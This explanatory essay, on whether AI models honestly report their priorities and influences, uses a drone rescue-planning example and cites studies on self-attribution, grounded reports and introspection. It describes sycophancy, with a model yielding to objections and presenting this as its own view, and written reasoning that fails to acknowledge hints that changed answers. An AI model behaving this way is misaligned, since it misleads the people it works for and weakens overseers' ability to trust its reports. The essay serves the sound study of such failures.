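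Training can make a model better at reporting what influenced it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to report whether outside information had affected its answer. To test whether the reports added information, the researchers took answers that matched a suggestion and had a program predict which ones the suggestion had influenced. Using only the question and the suggestion, the program ranked an influenced answer above an uninfluenced one 78% of the time. Adding the model's own report raised this to 87%, so the reports contained information that an outsider couldn't easily guess. The paper describes this result as accurate self-attribution and explicitly does not claim that it shows introspection.

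The improvement was uneven. On a reworded version of the test, the model's score rose by 0.21 for the output of a software tool and by 0.15 for another AI system's answer, both of which it had practised on. It rose by only 0.03 for notes in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user arrives. The reworded note told the model not to mention it, which may have limited the gain. This weakness matters for a team because a developer would probably put a priority such as "avoid losing the aircraft" in the system prompt.

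### A partner that always gives way

Suppose the coordinator objects to keeping the drone in reserve, and the model replies that she is right and it should fly. Whether she has learned anything depends on what it would have replied to a bad objection. Let "right" mean that her objection really does change which option comes out ahead. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{yields})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{yields})} = \frac{P(\text{yields}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{yields}\mid\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}.$$

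If she starts with a 50% chance of being right, and the model yields to 90% of good objections and 30% of bad ones, its agreement raises her chance to 75%. If it yields to every objection, the first fraction on the right is 1 and her chance stays at 50%. If it never yields, its refusal also leaves her chance at 50%.

A model that yields too easily also misleads her about how it weighs the reserve against the search. For the planner that counts the reserve double, the faint whistle shouldn't change the decision, because the reserve still scores higher, 0.4 to 0.35. If the model gives way anyway and presents this as its own view, she could reasonably conclude that it counts the reserve less than 1.75 times as much as the search (0.35 divided by the 0.2 chance that a ground party needs the drone). She would then plan the next flight with the wrong weight.

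A model can follow an order without conceding the argument. It can launch the drone and tell the coordinator that it still ranks the reserve higher, so she knows that she has overruled a priority. If the model pretends to agree, neither she nor anyone who reads the log will know that they disagreed.

Mirsky and colleagues warn that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can reinforce agreement at the expense of useful correction. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable safeguard against this. In Young's experiment, models acknowledged only 53.9% of the sycophancy hints that had changed their answers, and on average only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency.

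A persuasive defence of a ranking doesn't show that a model holds it, either. Zhang and Xiao's team asked their ten models to argue for one side of a conflict and then for the other. In 93 of the 100 combinations of ten values and ten models, support for the value was highest when the model had to argue for it and lowest when it had to argue against it, with the neutral answer in between. Following such instructions is often useful, but a model that can defend either ranking on request will also sound convincing when it defends the one the coordinator already prefers.

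The team could test whether a model concedes because of new facts or because of pressure. In some trials, they could repeat an objection more forcefully without adding facts, and in others, add a fact that ought to reverse the decision. A useful partner would change its answer far more often when given the new fact. Plunkett's experiments didn't test this, because each report answered a single question in a fresh conversation. A model might state its weights accurately when first asked and then revise them to please the person who objects.

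### Checking from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signs that a report and a decision have a common cause. Atkinson and colleagues call a report "grounded" if the process it describes produced the report. A report can be accurate without being grounded, just as a person can guess their own motives correctly by luck.

They trained 64 small add-ons for the Qwen model, in pairs. Both members of a pair learned the same new character's preferences and chose well, but one sat on a version of the model that reported its weights accurately and the other on a version that didn't. The researchers then switched each add-on from off to on in small steps and calculated how much each of its parts contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once for choices and once for reports, which gave two lists of contributions, $a$ and $b$. The similarity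 of the lists is

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 if choosing and reporting rely on the same parts in the same proportions, and 0 if the two lists are unrelated.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate models, choices and reports both depended most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, reports still depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49. This suggests that the inaccurate models composed their reports before the preferences behind their choices were available. Restricting training to the first 10 to 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller Qwen model made its reports much more accurate. Developers might therefore be able to encourage honest reports by controlling where a model stores what it learns.

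The check is useful because people can apply it without reading the report or knowing the true weights. So far it works only on groups of models. The scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap, so a low score isn't strong evidence that a particular model's reports are wrong. Across 100 characters within one model, similarity and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.2). The preferences were also simple sums of five attributes, and nobody knows whether the method would work for the messier priorities of a real planner.

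Researchers have also studied whether models can notice changes in their own internal states. A model that could do this might warn its team that something had altered its priorities. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model. The model sometimes reported something unusual and occasionally named the concept, and production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion.

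Singh and colleagues doubt that this amounts to self-monitoring. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed a model towards a concept, with no change to its internals. Four models with public weights often reported tampering in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish it from the effects of the prompt. The models seem to detect that something is odd but not what caused it. A planner with this ability might give the same warning about a strange message from the coordinator as about a real change to its priorities.

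A rescue team that rents a model from a company usually can't inspect the model's internals, but it can copy the behavioural half of Plunkett's method. The team could give the model 50 invented rescues that vary the odds, the battery and the weather, estimate from its choices how much weight it gives each factor, and compare those estimates with the weights it reports. Some of the rescues should include urgent deadlines and an insistent coordinator, because the team will have to rely on the model's answer under those conditions.
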